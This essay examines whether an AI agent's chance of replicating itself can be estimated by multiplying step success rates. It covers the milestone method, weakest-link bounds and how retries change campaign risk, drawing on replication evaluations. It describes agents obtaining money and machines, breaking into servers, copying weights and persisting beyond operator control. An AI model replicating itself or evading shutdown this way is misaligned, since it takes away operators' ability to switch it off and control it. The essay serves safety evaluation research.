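# Can the chance that an AI replicates itself be found by multiplying step probabilities? The objection from retries and alternative routes

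## The steps of AI replication and how their probabilities are multiplied

AI replication means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Safety researchers study it because copies are hard to get rid of. An operator can switch off a system that runs in one place, but Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that once an agent spreads by itself, someone has to disable every copy.

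To replicate, an agent has to complete several steps, such as finding a machine and starting the copy on it. Evaluators can test such steps separately far more easily than the whole task, so one way to estimate the agent's chance of replicating is to measure a success rate for each step and multiply the rates. The obvious objection is that an adaptive agent can try again after a failure, switch to another provider, or find a way around the step that stopped it, and the product doesn't account for any of this. How much the objection matters depends on what the multiplication assumes and which question the product is meant to answer.

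The concern took much of its present shape in December 2023, when Kinniment, Sato and colleagues published *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. They built four agents from the language models of the day and set them twelve tasks, from searching a file system for a password to running a phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The paper's lasting contribution was its definition of "autonomous replication and adaptation", which names four abilities: making money, turning money into computing power, installing oneself on new systems, and recognising when a strategy fails and adopting another. The objection to multiplying step probabilities rests on the last of these abilities.

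AI developers wrote autonomous replication into their safety policies but have since given it less weight, as Air and colleagues document. Anthropic at first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### What an agent has to copy, and onto what

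A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the open release of AI models, defines weights as the numerical parameters that fix how the model behaves. They hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called "open-weight". Others keep it on their own servers and sell access to the model.

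A model's weights by themselves only turn text into more text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI agent as one that can use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals with little or no human oversight, and for that the model needs a program around it. In Kinniment and colleagues' version, the program sent the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model wrote out its next action, the program carried it out on a computer and added the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeated. They call this program scaffolding, and Air and colleagues call it a harness. A copy of an agent therefore needs the weights, the harness and the prompt that sets the goal.

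The agent also needs a computer that can run the copy, and an ordinary office computer can't run a large model. Air and colleagues ran a model with 122 billion parameters on two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and smaller models of 27 and 35 billion parameters on one such processor. At one byte per parameter, the largest model takes up 122 gigabytes, which is more than one of these processors can hold. To get a suitable machine, the agent needs money to rent one, an account somebody else pays for, or a way into someone else's machine. Then it must transfer the model's files, install the software that runs the model, start it, and check that the copy answers a request.

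Definitions differ on what must happen after that. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete, functional replica on other machines: weights, application code and the environment in which they run. Air and colleagues count a run as successful once the replica answers, regardless of what happens to it later. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, also requires persistence. This matters because a copy that disappears when its first bill is due hardly counts as a replica. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), an agent would have to acquire and spend its own funds, buy new places to run and treat each host as disposable in order to keep operating. Some current agents already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

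Replication in the full sense has five parts: resources, a suitable machine, transfer of the files, a copy that responds, and continued operation. Other divisions are just as good. Air and colleagues track eight milestones, four for breaking into the target and four for copying. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses four groups of tasks: obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there.

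### The chain rule

Write A₁ for the event that the agent completes the first step, A₂ for the second, and so on. The expression P(A₂ | A₁) stands for the probability of the second step given that the agent has done the first. The chain rule of probability then reads

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₅) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂) × … × P(A₅ | A₁ and … and A₄).

The multiplication rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(A₂ | A₁) equals P(A₁ and A₂) divided by P(A₁), so multiplying it by P(A₁) gives the probability that both events happen. Each further factor adds one more event in the same way.

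The example below has five steps. Its rates are fictitious and describe no real system.

| Step | Success means | Success rate, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or an account | The agent can pay, or somebody's account pays for it | 0.9 | 90% |
| A machine | It controls a computer that can run the model | 0.3 | 27% |
| Transfer | All the files arrive intact | 0.8 | 21.6% |
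| A working copy | The copy answers requests | 0.6 | 13.0% |
| Staying up | The copy is still running after a set period | 0.5 | 6.5% |

Out of 10,000 runs, the AI finds money in 9,000, gets a machine in 2,700 of those, moves the files in 2,160, starts a copy that answers in 1,296, and still has one at the end in 648, or about 6.5% of all runs. Air and colleagues stop counting once the copy answers, which would give about 13% for the same runs.

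Dividing the task into more steps does not lower the result, although long lists of obstacles tend to make a task look hopeless. If getting a machine requires passing an identity check (0.5, say) and then persuading the provider to release a powerful one (0.6), the two rates multiply to 0.3, the same as when getting a machine is counted as one step.

The steps also don't have to be independent of one another, because each factor already takes the earlier steps into account. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) relies on this for the successive steps of a model's reasoning. But each rate has to be measured on the cases that reach that step. Suppose half the machines that the agent obtains are roomy and half are cramped, and that the transfer works equally well on both. A copy starts properly on 90% of the roomy machines and 30% of the cramped ones, which averages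 to the 0.6 in the table. Once started, it stays up 60% of the time on a roomy machine and 20% of the time on a cramped one. Three quarters of the copies that start are on roomy machines, so the rate for staying up is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, which also matches the table. But an evaluator who tested the last step on equal numbers of both would measure 0.4, and the product would come to 5.2%. The error would come not from the chain rule but from measuring the last step on a different mix of machines than the earlier steps would deliver. Any method that starts the agent from a prepared state at each step runs this risk.

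### Three assumptions that the chain rule does not supply

If the rates are right, 6.5% is the chance that the agent completes these five steps in this order, each at the first attempt. People who quote such a figure usually mean the overall chance that the agent replicates. To use it that way, they have to assume that every step is necessary, that the order is fixed, and that each step gets only one attempt.

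A step assumed to be necessary can turn out not to be, even in a small laboratory task. In one experiment by Air and colleagues, the agent was supposed to extract a password, use it to log in to the target machine and then gain full control. Excluding runs in which the model refused the task, the agent logged in 79% of the time and gained full control 94% of the time. Multiplying step probabilities that include the login could not give more than 79%. The agent could skip the login because a flaw in that target let it run commands directly. In some other runs, the agent downloaded the model's weights from a public website when it could have copied them from its own machine, though nobody had suggested this.

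Claims about real obstacles can depend on the same assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, gives identity checks at cloud providers as an example of a key step that models of the time could not reliably complete. These checks are a serious barrier to an agent that tries to rent a machine, but not to one that breaks into a machine instead. Air and colleagues had their agents break into servers, though each server had one easy flaw and no further defences.

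The chain rule works for steps in any order, since P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) equals P(A₂) × P(A₁ | A₂), but success rates measured in one order can't simply be reused for another. In the example, 0.3 is the chance that an agent that already has money gets a machine. An agent might instead take over a machine first and use it to earn money. The calculation then requires the chance of getting a machine without money and the chance of earning money with a machine. Tests that always provide the money first don't measure either of these.

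The 0.3 is the chance that one application to one provider succeeds, and it doesn't account for what the agent does after a refusal. If the agent can apply elsewhere, its chance of eventually getting a machine is at least 0.3 and possibly much higher, depending on what it lost through the refusal and whether the next provider refuses for the same reason.

A model can keep some of the assumptions and drop others. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) do this in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a mathematical study of how much a series of failed tests can prove about an agent. In their model, the agent must complete a chain of milestones in a set order. They explicitly exclude skipped milestones and alternative routes, and list this exclusion as a limitation of their results, but they let the agent try as often as its budget allows.

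All three assumptions lower the estimate. Passing five steps in order at the first attempt is one way to replicate, so the overall chance of replicating is at least 6.5%, provided the rates hold under the conditions the agent meets. They may not, because AISI describes its replication tasks as simplified versions of the real actions and warns that success on them does not guarantee success outside the test. If the true rates are lower, the minimum is lower too. If the rates do hold, a defender of the multiplied estimate has to show that second attempts and other routes add little to the minimum, while a critic has to show that they add a lot.

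### One run, a campaign, and a growing number of copies

How much they add also depends on what the number is for. People use a figure like 6.5% to judge whether one run will succeed, whether the agent will eventually succeed, or whether its copies will multiply.

Multiplying step probabilities works best for a single run, but an evaluator still has to decide what counts as one attempt. Kinniment and colleagues ended a run when the agent returned an answer or clearly would not finish, for instance because it was stuck in a loop, so an agent could fail at one approach and try another within the same run. In one run, a CAPTCHA appeared during a browsing session and the human overseer closed the session; the agent then tried other approaches, without success. A success rate of 0.3 measured over runs like this already includes some retrying, whereas the same rate measured over single applications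 to a provider includes none, so the two kinds of rate should not be multiplied together without some adjustment.

A campaign is everything the agent attempts before it succeeds, gives up or is stopped. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that failures in tests from prepared states are evidence about single attempts, while the risk of deploying an agent concerns a campaign of many. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or a cloud company deciding how closely to check its customers, will mostly care about the campaign. If each run has a 6.5% chance of success, a campaign could still almost always fail because the first failure gets the agent caught, or nearly always succeed because failures barely set the agent back and it has hundreds of tries.

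Sustained growth requires more than one successful copy. Kinniment and colleagues worried about what an AI system could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which is far beyond a single replication. Air and colleagues therefore count a run as a success if the replica answers requests, and treat its ability to attack a new target and copy itself as a separate, stricter test. For the number of copies to keep growing, each copy must set up, on average, more than one other before it shuts down. The 6.5% figure doesn't account for how many tries a copy gets or how long it runs. An agent whose campaigns almost always produce a copy may still fail to spread if copies lose their machines faster than they can find new ones.

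## The case for multiplying step probabilities

An agent that replicates in one run out of 10,000 needs 10,000 runs, on average, to succeed once. An evaluator who does 10,000 runs still has a 37% chance of seeing no success, and needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Estimating the rate takes even more runs. For an event with a chance of one in 100,000, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) puts the number of samples needed at around a million, and *SCARCE* (2026) puts it at ten million. A million samples would contain about ten cases, which gives a typical error of about a third of the true rate. Ten million would contain about a hundred, which reduces the error to a tenth.

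Engineers accept such numbers when each test takes few resources. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that the computerised protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support the claim that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. A replication run takes far more resources because it ties up machines and model time, and Kinniment and colleagues also had a human overseer.

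### The milestone method

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper way in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Their milestone method, as Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe it, has four stages:

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order, each with its own test of success.
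2. For each milestone, prepare the state in which an agent would find itself after passing all the earlier ones. For "start a working copy", this could be a machine under the agent's control with the model's files already on it.
3. Run the agent from that state several times and record the share of runs that pass the milestone.
4. Multiply the shares.

Phuong and colleagues prepared each state from a "golden" solution, in which a human had already completed the earlier milestones. Højmark and colleagues used the agent's own work. They ran the agent 100 times up to the first milestone and saved the text of every run that passed and the number of messages it had left. They then started 100 attempts at the second milestone, each from a saved run drawn at random, and repeated this process for each later milestone.

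Suppose a task has four steps and the agent has a one in ten chance of passing each, so it completes the task about once in 10,000 runs. If the evaluator runs the whole task 10,000 times, about 9,000 runs stop at the first step and only about ten reach the fourth, so the evaluator learns almost nothing about the later steps. If the evaluator instead does 100 runs from the start of each step, 400 in all, it can expect about ten successes at every step.

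The idea is much older than AI agents. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace it to "multilevel splitting", which Kahn and Harris described in 1951 for estimating the transmission of particles. Reliability engineers use a closely related method called subset simulation. According to *SCARCE*, it needs about 100,000 samples to estimate a one-in-100,000 chance, a hundredth of what plain sampling needs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies an adaptive version to rare behaviours of language models, where it less often returns a useless estimate of zero.

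### Why the multiplied estimate varies less

If an evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, the estimates would scatter around some average. Variance measures that scatter, and dividing it by the square of the true probability gives the relative variance, which makes large and small probabilities comparable. For N end-to-end runs of a task with success probability p, the relative variance is

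(1/p − 1) / N.

For N runs at each of n steps with success rates p₁ to pₙ, Højmark and colleagues obtain

[(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)] / N.

With four steps at 1/10, the end-to-end test gives 9,999/N and the milestone method 36/N.

The second expression never exceeds the first. Let xᵢ = 1/pᵢ − 1, which is never negative. Since p is the product of the step rates, 1/p equals (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + xₙ). Multiplying this out gives 1 + x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ plus other nonnegative terms, so 1/p − 1 is at least the sum of the xᵢ.

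Højmark and colleagues' comparison needs two adjustments. Their formula leaves out some small terms, so with 100 runs per step it gives a relative variance of 0.36, while the exact value is 0.41. They also allow N runs for every step, which gives the milestone method four times as many runs as the end-to-end test. With 400 runs for each method, the relative variance is 0.41 for the milestone method and 25 for the end-to-end test. The milestone estimate would then typically be off by about two thirds of the true value, which is rough but usable. The end-to-end test would give an estimate of zero 96% of the time.

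The milestone method's statistical advantage is strong only when success is rare, and it can disappear for easier tasks. The five fictitious rates from the previous section multiply to 6.5%. If the evaluator divides a fixed number of runs equally among the steps, the relative variance is about 22 divided by the total number of runs, compared with 14 divided by the same total for end-to-end runs. Runs that start partway through are shorter, which partly offsets the higher variance, but at 6.5% an evaluator might as well run the whole task.

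### Forty failures and a bound of one in 2,700

Google DeepMind used the method in 2024 to test models for "self-proliferation", meaning abilities such as setting up infrastructure and acquiring resources. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. In unguided runs, no expert helped choose among the actions that the model proposed.

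Multiplying the four shares gives zero, but ten failures don't prove that a step is impossible. An agent with a 31% success rate would still fail ten times in a row about one time in forty. Phuong and colleagues therefore calculated an upper bound. They started by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, separately for each milestone. Ten failures shift most of the weight to low rates and bring the average down to one in twelve. They then used the four resulting distributions to work out the distribution of the product, and took the value that the product has a 97.5% probability of being below. This upper bound on the chance of success in one complete trial was less than one in 2,700.

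An end-to-end test would need about 10,000 failures in a row to justify the same bound, while the milestone method needed forty. This reduction in testing is the best practical argument for multiplying step probabilities. The figure is out of date because it describes models from early 2024. As Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues note in their reanalysis, it also covers a single trial, not a campaign.

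### The weakest-link argument

A sceptic who distrusts the product can still set an upper limit on the agent's chance. If a step is necessary, then whenever the agent replicates, it has also completed that step. The chance of replicating therefore can't be greater than the chance of completing the step. This holds for every necessary step, so

P(replication) ≤ the smallest of P(A₁), P(A₂), …, P(Aₙ).

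The proof doesn't depend on whether the steps are independent, what order they come in, or how often the agent tries. It only requires both sides of the inequality to refer to the same thing, either one run or one campaign. An agent with a 1% chance of passing an identity check on each attempt has a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 independent attempts, so a limit for that campaign has to use 63%. If the agent can't pass the check at all, the limit is zero however often it tries.

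For a single pass through the steps in order, the overall chance of success can't exceed the lowest step success rate, because the other factors in the product are at most 1. In the five-step example, the lowest rate is 0.3, for getting a machine, so the weakest-link argument gives a limit of 30%, while multiplication gives 6.5%. This limit is less precise, but it remains true in cases where the product is wrong.

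Suppose one target in ten has a certain flaw, and two steps both succeed on targets with the flaw and both fail on the rest. An evaluator who tests each step on fresh targets measures a 10% success rate for each and multiplies them to get 1%. But an agent that passes the first step must be on a flawed target, so it will also pass the second. Its true chance of passing both is therefore 10%, which equals the weakest-link limit. The correct second factor is the chance of passing the second step after passing the first. That chance is 1 here, and tests on fresh targets don't measure it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use an example of this form to show that average success rates are not enough.

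The same reasoning shows how much the one-in-2,700 figure depends on assumptions. Let q be the agent's true chance of completing the whole task. By the weakest-link argument, its success rate at each of the four steps is at least q. Each of the forty test runs therefore succeeded with probability at least q, and the chance that all forty failed is at most (1 − q)⁴⁰. This drops to 2.5% when q is 8.8%. So without any assumption about how the steps are related, forty failures support an upper limit of about 9%, the same limit as forty failed end-to-end runs.

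Bishop and Povyakalo derived the general rule for safety software whose parts engineers can test only separately. They avoided assuming that the parts fail independently, because different programs often contain similar faults. The 9% limit and the one-in-2,700 bound are not quite the same kind of statistic, but they differ by a factor of more than 200. Most of that difference comes from assuming that an agent that has really passed one step is no better at the next than the separate tests suggest. Even the 9% limit holds only if the prepared states are no harder than the states the agent would reach by itself.

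### Evidence of inability and evidence of ability

Tests of separate replication skills, such as AISI's four groups of tasks, are better evidence that an agent can't replicate than that it can. The agent's chance of completing every necessary step can't exceed its success rate at any one of them, so a single low rate is enough to make the overall chance low. High rates at every step don't ensure that the overall chance is high. If nothing is known about how the failures overlap, the guaranteed minimum is 1 minus the sum of the failure rates. Five steps at 95% guarantee at least a 75% chance of completing all five, but five steps at 80% guarantee nothing, because every run could fail at one of the steps. The minimum also covers only the steps that the evaluator thought to test.

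A claim of inability still needs a step that is necessary, and enough failures to separate "never" from "seldom". It also applies only to the model tested, so a developer who relies on a model's weakest step has to look for that step again in every new model. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, gave two models from the same family a computer security task in which the agent had to find a certain value, carry out eight further actions and then use the value. Without useful hints, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in only 57 of 87 runs, but across all conditions it finished the task in 205 of the 210 runs in which it found the value. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash found the value in 90 of 91 runs without useful hints, but across all conditions it finished only 90 of the 249 runs in which it found the value. The step of finding the value therefore limits the chance of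 success without useful hints to about 66% for the older model but 99% for the newer one, whose main obstacle comes later in the task.

### When the product is too high

Multiplying step probabilities can overestimate an agent's chance of replicating itself, although critics mostly complain that it underestimates it. An evaluator setting up a machine to test the copying step will probably provide an empty disk and working software, whereas an agent that reached that step by itself might have a nearly full disk and files left over from two failed installations.

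Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, measured this kind of difference with a simulated household robot. When its skills started from clean snapshots of human demonstrations, six of the seven succeeded in 77% to 100% of trials. At 90% per step, a thirteen-step task should succeed about a quarter of the time. But when each skill started where the previous one had left off, the robot got through only a fifth of the steps on average and almost never completed a task, even though it was allowed to retry. For example, it might drive to a place where it could see a can but not reach it. The samples were small, with as few as six trials for some skills, and the two settings used different success criteria, but the drop is much too large for these limitations alone to explain.

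An agent's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models look up a number in each turn and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect in the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99%, more than half would have remained so for 68 turns. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, its later accuracy was much higher, and when they inserted more mistakes, its accuracy fell. An evaluator who starts every test from a correct history would miss this effect. Models that reason before they answer largely escaped it even in 2025, so it probably matters less for current agents.

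A model may also fail to combine skills it has separately, even when nothing is wrong with the starting state. *AgentCoMa* (2025) tested models on two-step problems that mix common sense and arithmetic. On average, the models solved 80% of the separate steps but only 51% of the whole problems. Multiplying two 80% success rates would give 64%. Most of the failures occurred on problems where the same model could solve both steps separately, and *STaD* (2026) found the same pattern in some of the models it examined.

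Longer tasks make the gap wider. *SkillHorizon* (2026) covers 5,250 runs by five models. Among runs that ended with at least 80% of their local goals met, 92% completed the whole task at the smallest workload and 66% at the largest. In one environment, agents passed on a script's correct output, but the next operation rejected it because it broke a rule that applied only at that step. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, likewise found that skill at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success at the whole task.

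If prepared states are easier than real ones, the product overstates the agent's chance, so it still works as an upper limit. But prepared states can also be harder. In the previous section's example, testing on an equal mix of roomy and cramped machines made the last step look too hard, and the flawed targets above have the same effect. For the product to be a safe limit, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues require that the agent's chance at the next step never exceeds the rate measured from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Tests from prepared states can't check this requirement, which they call the transport assumption.

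Evaluators can avoid the problem by starting from states that the agent has reached itself, as Højmark and colleagues did, although their estimates still tended to be too low when only the final answer counted. They can also record milestones within whole runs. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) does this in a test where an agent manages an online service and may start more copies of itself when demand rises. The test records whether the agent checks the load, decides to expand, starts a copy and confirms that the load has fallen. But either approach works only if the agent sometimes gets through the early steps. The Gemini 1.0 models failed the first milestone of "Implement paper" ten times out of ten, so there were no successful runs from which to start the second. The milestone method is most useful when success is rarest, but evaluators may then have only prepared states to start from.

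The accuracy of the multiplied estimate also depends on what a mistake does to the agent's situation. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave models data-processing tasks of up to sixteen steps and tested them both from prepared states and in free runs. A 27-billion-parameter model without special training for these tasks chose the right action in 82% of the prepared states from the fifth step onwards. Multiplying that rate over twelve steps gives about a 9% chance of success, yet the model completed 16 of 20 tasks in free runs. The software rejected wrong calls and left the data unchanged, so a mistake used up one call but left the working state as clean as a prepared one. The model could make twice as many calls as the task required.

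## The retry objection and what a failed attempt erases

In Nie and colleagues' experiment, the models could try again after a mistake and usually finished. Critics of the multiplied estimate expect the same of an agent that tries to replicate. The 6.5% in the five-step example is the agent's chance of passing every step without a failure, but the danger comes from an agent that can fail many times and only has to succeed once. How much retries raise its chance of success depends on how many attempts it gets and how much of its work each failure destroys.

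### Three restarts, or three tries at each step

Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The same reasoning works for whole runs. Under full reset, a failure sends the agent back to the first step. If one run through all the steps succeeds with probability P, then n runs produce at least one success with probability

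1 − (1 − P)ⁿ.

In the example, P is 0.0648, so the chance of at least one success is 18% in three runs, a little over half in eleven, and 95% in 45. As long as nP is small, the formula gives approximately nP, so the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs.

Under full retention, a failure costs only the attempt, and the agent keeps every step it has completed. Suppose it gets up to three tries at each step:

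| Step | One try | Up to three tries |
|---|---|---|
| Money or an account | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| A machine | 0.3 | 0.657 |
| Transfer | 0.8 | 0.992 |
| A working copy | 0.6 | 0.936 |
| Staying up | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| All five | 6.5% | 53% |

Three tries at each step give a 53% chance of success, while three restarts give 18%. The higher chance doesn't require more attempts. Three restarts take about 7.1 single-step attempts on average, because most runs end early, while three tries per step take about 6.2. The restarting agent spends many of its attempts repeating steps it has already passed.

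The difference is larger if the agent never gives up. A step with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average. Under full retention, the total is the sum of these averages, 1/0.9 + 1/0.3 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.5, or about 9.4 attempts. Under full reset, the agent needs an average of 1/P, or 15.4, runs of about 2.5 attempts each, for a total of about 39 attempts. For a task with four steps that each succeed one time in ten, the averages are 40 attempts under full retention and 11,110 under full reset. The objection therefore matters most when the steps are hard, which is also when evaluators most need to estimate the overall chance by multiplying.

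Both formulas use the same success rate for every attempt. If a single fact makes every attempt fail, or if the first failure gets the agent caught, retries add less than the formulas suggest. An agent that learns from its failures may gain more. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) compared two versions of a research agent that had to repair its own faulty programs. The version that kept a list of failed patterns and avoided them fixed the fault at the first attempt in 72% of cases and needed 1.40 attempts on average. The version without the list fixed it at the first attempt in 41% of cases and needed 6.43 attempts on average. At a constant success rate of 41%, the average would have been only about 2.4, so retries without the list did much worse than the formula predicts, either because the agent repeated its mistakes or because some faults were harder than others.

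### Counting the ways to finish

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive upper limits on the risk of a campaign that don't require the attempts to be independent. Suppose the agent has k steps to pass and a budget of B attempts, each of them at one step, and let p₁ to pₖ be the step success rates. Under full reset, the chance of finishing within the budget is at most

(B − k + 1) × p₁p₂…pₖ,

and under full retention it is at most

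(B choose k) × p₁p₂…pₖ.

Under full reset, the agent finishes only if it succeeds at all k steps in a row. This run of successes can end at attempt k at the earliest and attempt B at the latest, so it has B − k + 1 possible positions. The chance of a complete run in any one position is at most the product of the step rates. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances, so the agent's chance of finishing is at most that product times the number of positions.

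Under full retention, the successes don't have to be consecutive. The agent might pass the first step on its third attempt and the second step on its tenth. Each way of finishing corresponds to a choice of k attempts out of B, and there are "B choose k" such choices, or B! / (k! (B − k)!). With four steps and 20 attempts, there are 17 positions for an unbroken series but 4,845 ways to choose four successful attempts. The upper limit under full retention is therefore 285 times as high.

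Many tasks fall between full reset and full retention. In these tasks, a failure sends the agent back to the last checkpoint it reached, so it loses only the work done since then. If checkpoints divide the chain into s segments, the factor becomes (B − k + s choose s). One segment gives the formula for full reset, and k segments give the formula for full retention. The table applies the rule to four steps and 20 attempts, with a success rate of one in ten at every step. The last column gives the actual chance for independent attempts, calculated by tracking the agent's position from one attempt to the next.

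| Where progress is safe | Segments | Factor | Upper limit | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 17 | 0.17% | 0.15% |
| After step 2 | 2 | 153 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| After steps 2 and 3 | 3 | 969 | 9.7% | 4.0% |
| After every step | 4 | 4,845 | 48% | 13% |

A single run through these four steps has a 0.01% chance of success. With twenty attempts at individual steps, the chance rises to 0.15% if every failure erases all progress, and to 13% if failures erase none.

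The upper limits are fairly close to the actual chances when success is rare. They become too high when success is common, because the sum counts a campaign once for each way it could have finished. In the five-step example with 15 attempts and full retention, the factor is 3,003. Multiplying that by 6.5% gives far more than 100%, so the limit is useless there.

When success is rare, the risk also grows faster with the budget under full retention than under full reset. If each of the k steps has the same low success rate p, the risk is about Bpᵏ under full reset and about (Bp)ᵏ/k! under full retention. With four steps, doubling the budget B doubles the risk under full reset but multiplies it by sixteen under full retention.

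### Where the checkpoint lies

A checkpoint after an easy step helps little. Suppose the agent in the five-step example keeps its money after any failure but has to repeat everything else, and gets three tries at the money and three at the other four steps together. Its chance of replicating is 20%, only slightly more than the 18% from three complete restarts, because getting money is an easy step. If it also keeps the machine, and gets three tries at the first two steps together and three at the last three together, the chance is 34%. Getting a machine is the hardest step in the example, so the agent gains most from not having to repeat it.

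In a long campaign, the longest stretch without a checkpoint matters most. Suppose a task has four steps, each with a one in 100 chance of success, and an agent has 10,000 attempts. If a checkpoint separates the first three steps from the last, the last step takes about 100 attempts and barely lowers the agent's chance of finishing. The first three take about a million, so that chance is about 1%. With no checkpoint, it is about 0.01%. With a checkpoint after every step, the whole task takes 400 attempts on average, and the agent is almost certain to finish.

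Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues conclude that an evaluator should concentrate tests on the segments the agent would still rarely complete within its budget. The number of tests needed depends heavily on how much progress a failed attempt erases. To support the claim that a campaign of a million attempts at a four-step task carries a risk of at most one in 10,000, their method needs about 1,200 failed tests under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

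Replication would probably follow a mix of these rules. A failed installation usually leaves the machine and the model's files in place, so the agent can repeat that step alone. If it loses the machine, it also loses the files and installed software, but keeps the money in an account it controls. If the provider closes the account, the agent may have to start again from nothing. A single success rate for each step doesn't include this information, so an evaluator estimating the risk of a campaign also has to record what each kind of failure destroys.

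### 185 attempts or ten

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied their model to the "Implement paper" task, where the Gemini 1.0 models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. From this record, they calculated how many attempts could be made while keeping the overall chance of success at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts under full reset and ten under full retention.

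The calculation starts from the forty failures themselves and doesn't use the bound of one in 2,700 that Phuong and colleagues had derived from them. It considers every combination of four step rates under which forty failures in a row would have a chance of at least 2.5%, that is, every combination with

[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]¹⁰ ≥ 0.025.

If all four rates are equal, each can be as high as 8.8%. If no allowed combination of rates gives the campaign more than a 1% chance of success, the record supports a campaign of that size.

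With 8.8% at every step, the product is about 0.00006. Under the formula for full reset, the risk stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts (B − 3 ≤ 166). A more exact computer-assisted calculation raises this limit to 185. Counted in whole trials, each running from the first step to the first failure or to completion, the record supports 166. This is close to the number of attempts because, at such low rates, most trials end at the first step.

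Under full retention, ten attempts at four steps come to only two or three tries per step. An agent could easily exceed that in an afternoon. More testing also helps much less than under full reset. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that with twenty failures at each step, the record would support at least 2,427 attempts under full reset but only 19 under full retention. With forty failures at each step, the figures would be 37,061 and 37. An evaluator who quadruples the tests can therefore allow a campaign about 200 times as long under full reset, but less than four times as long under full retention. If the agent loses only the attempt when it fails, the evaluator's effort has to grow roughly in proportion to the agent's.

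The figures of 185 and ten come from the same test record but rest on different assumptions about failures. Both depend on the agent passing the four steps in order, with no skipped steps or alternative routes, and on every attempt counting towards the budget. They also depend on the transport assumption, which fails if the agent gets better with practice, or if passing one step is a sign that it will pass the next. Without that assumption, the forty failures support a limit of only about 9% for a single run, so they can't support a limit of 1% for a campaign of any useful size.

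Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues therefore present the result as a conditional calculation and make no claim about the safety of the Gemini models. But the result shows that an evaluator can't turn a single-run estimate into a campaign estimate without deciding what a failed attempt erases.

### Retries that the step rate already includes

Defenders of the multiplied estimate can reply that a measured step rate usually includes some retries already, as it would in Kinniment and colleagues' runs. A critic who uses that rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of tries the agent makes, counts those retries twice.

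In the example's machine step, suppose one application to a provider succeeds 30% of the time, and the agent can apply to three providers during a test run. If the applications are independent, the evaluator will measure a success rate of 66%. A critic who mistakes this for the rate for one application and then allows for three of them overestimates the chance of success as 96%, which is the correct figure for nine applications (1 − 0.7⁹).

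Readers can make this mistake with published scores. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests for the separate skills that replication requires, reports results as "pass@10", which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. In 2025 the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. If every attempt at a task has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, a pass@10 of 50% means that a single attempt succeeds only 6.7% of the time, and three attempts would give 19%. Someone who mistook the 50% for a single-attempt rate would calculate 88% for three attempts, which is the correct figure for thirty. Pass@10 is still useful for supporting a claim of inability, because failing all ten attempts is stronger evidence than failing one.

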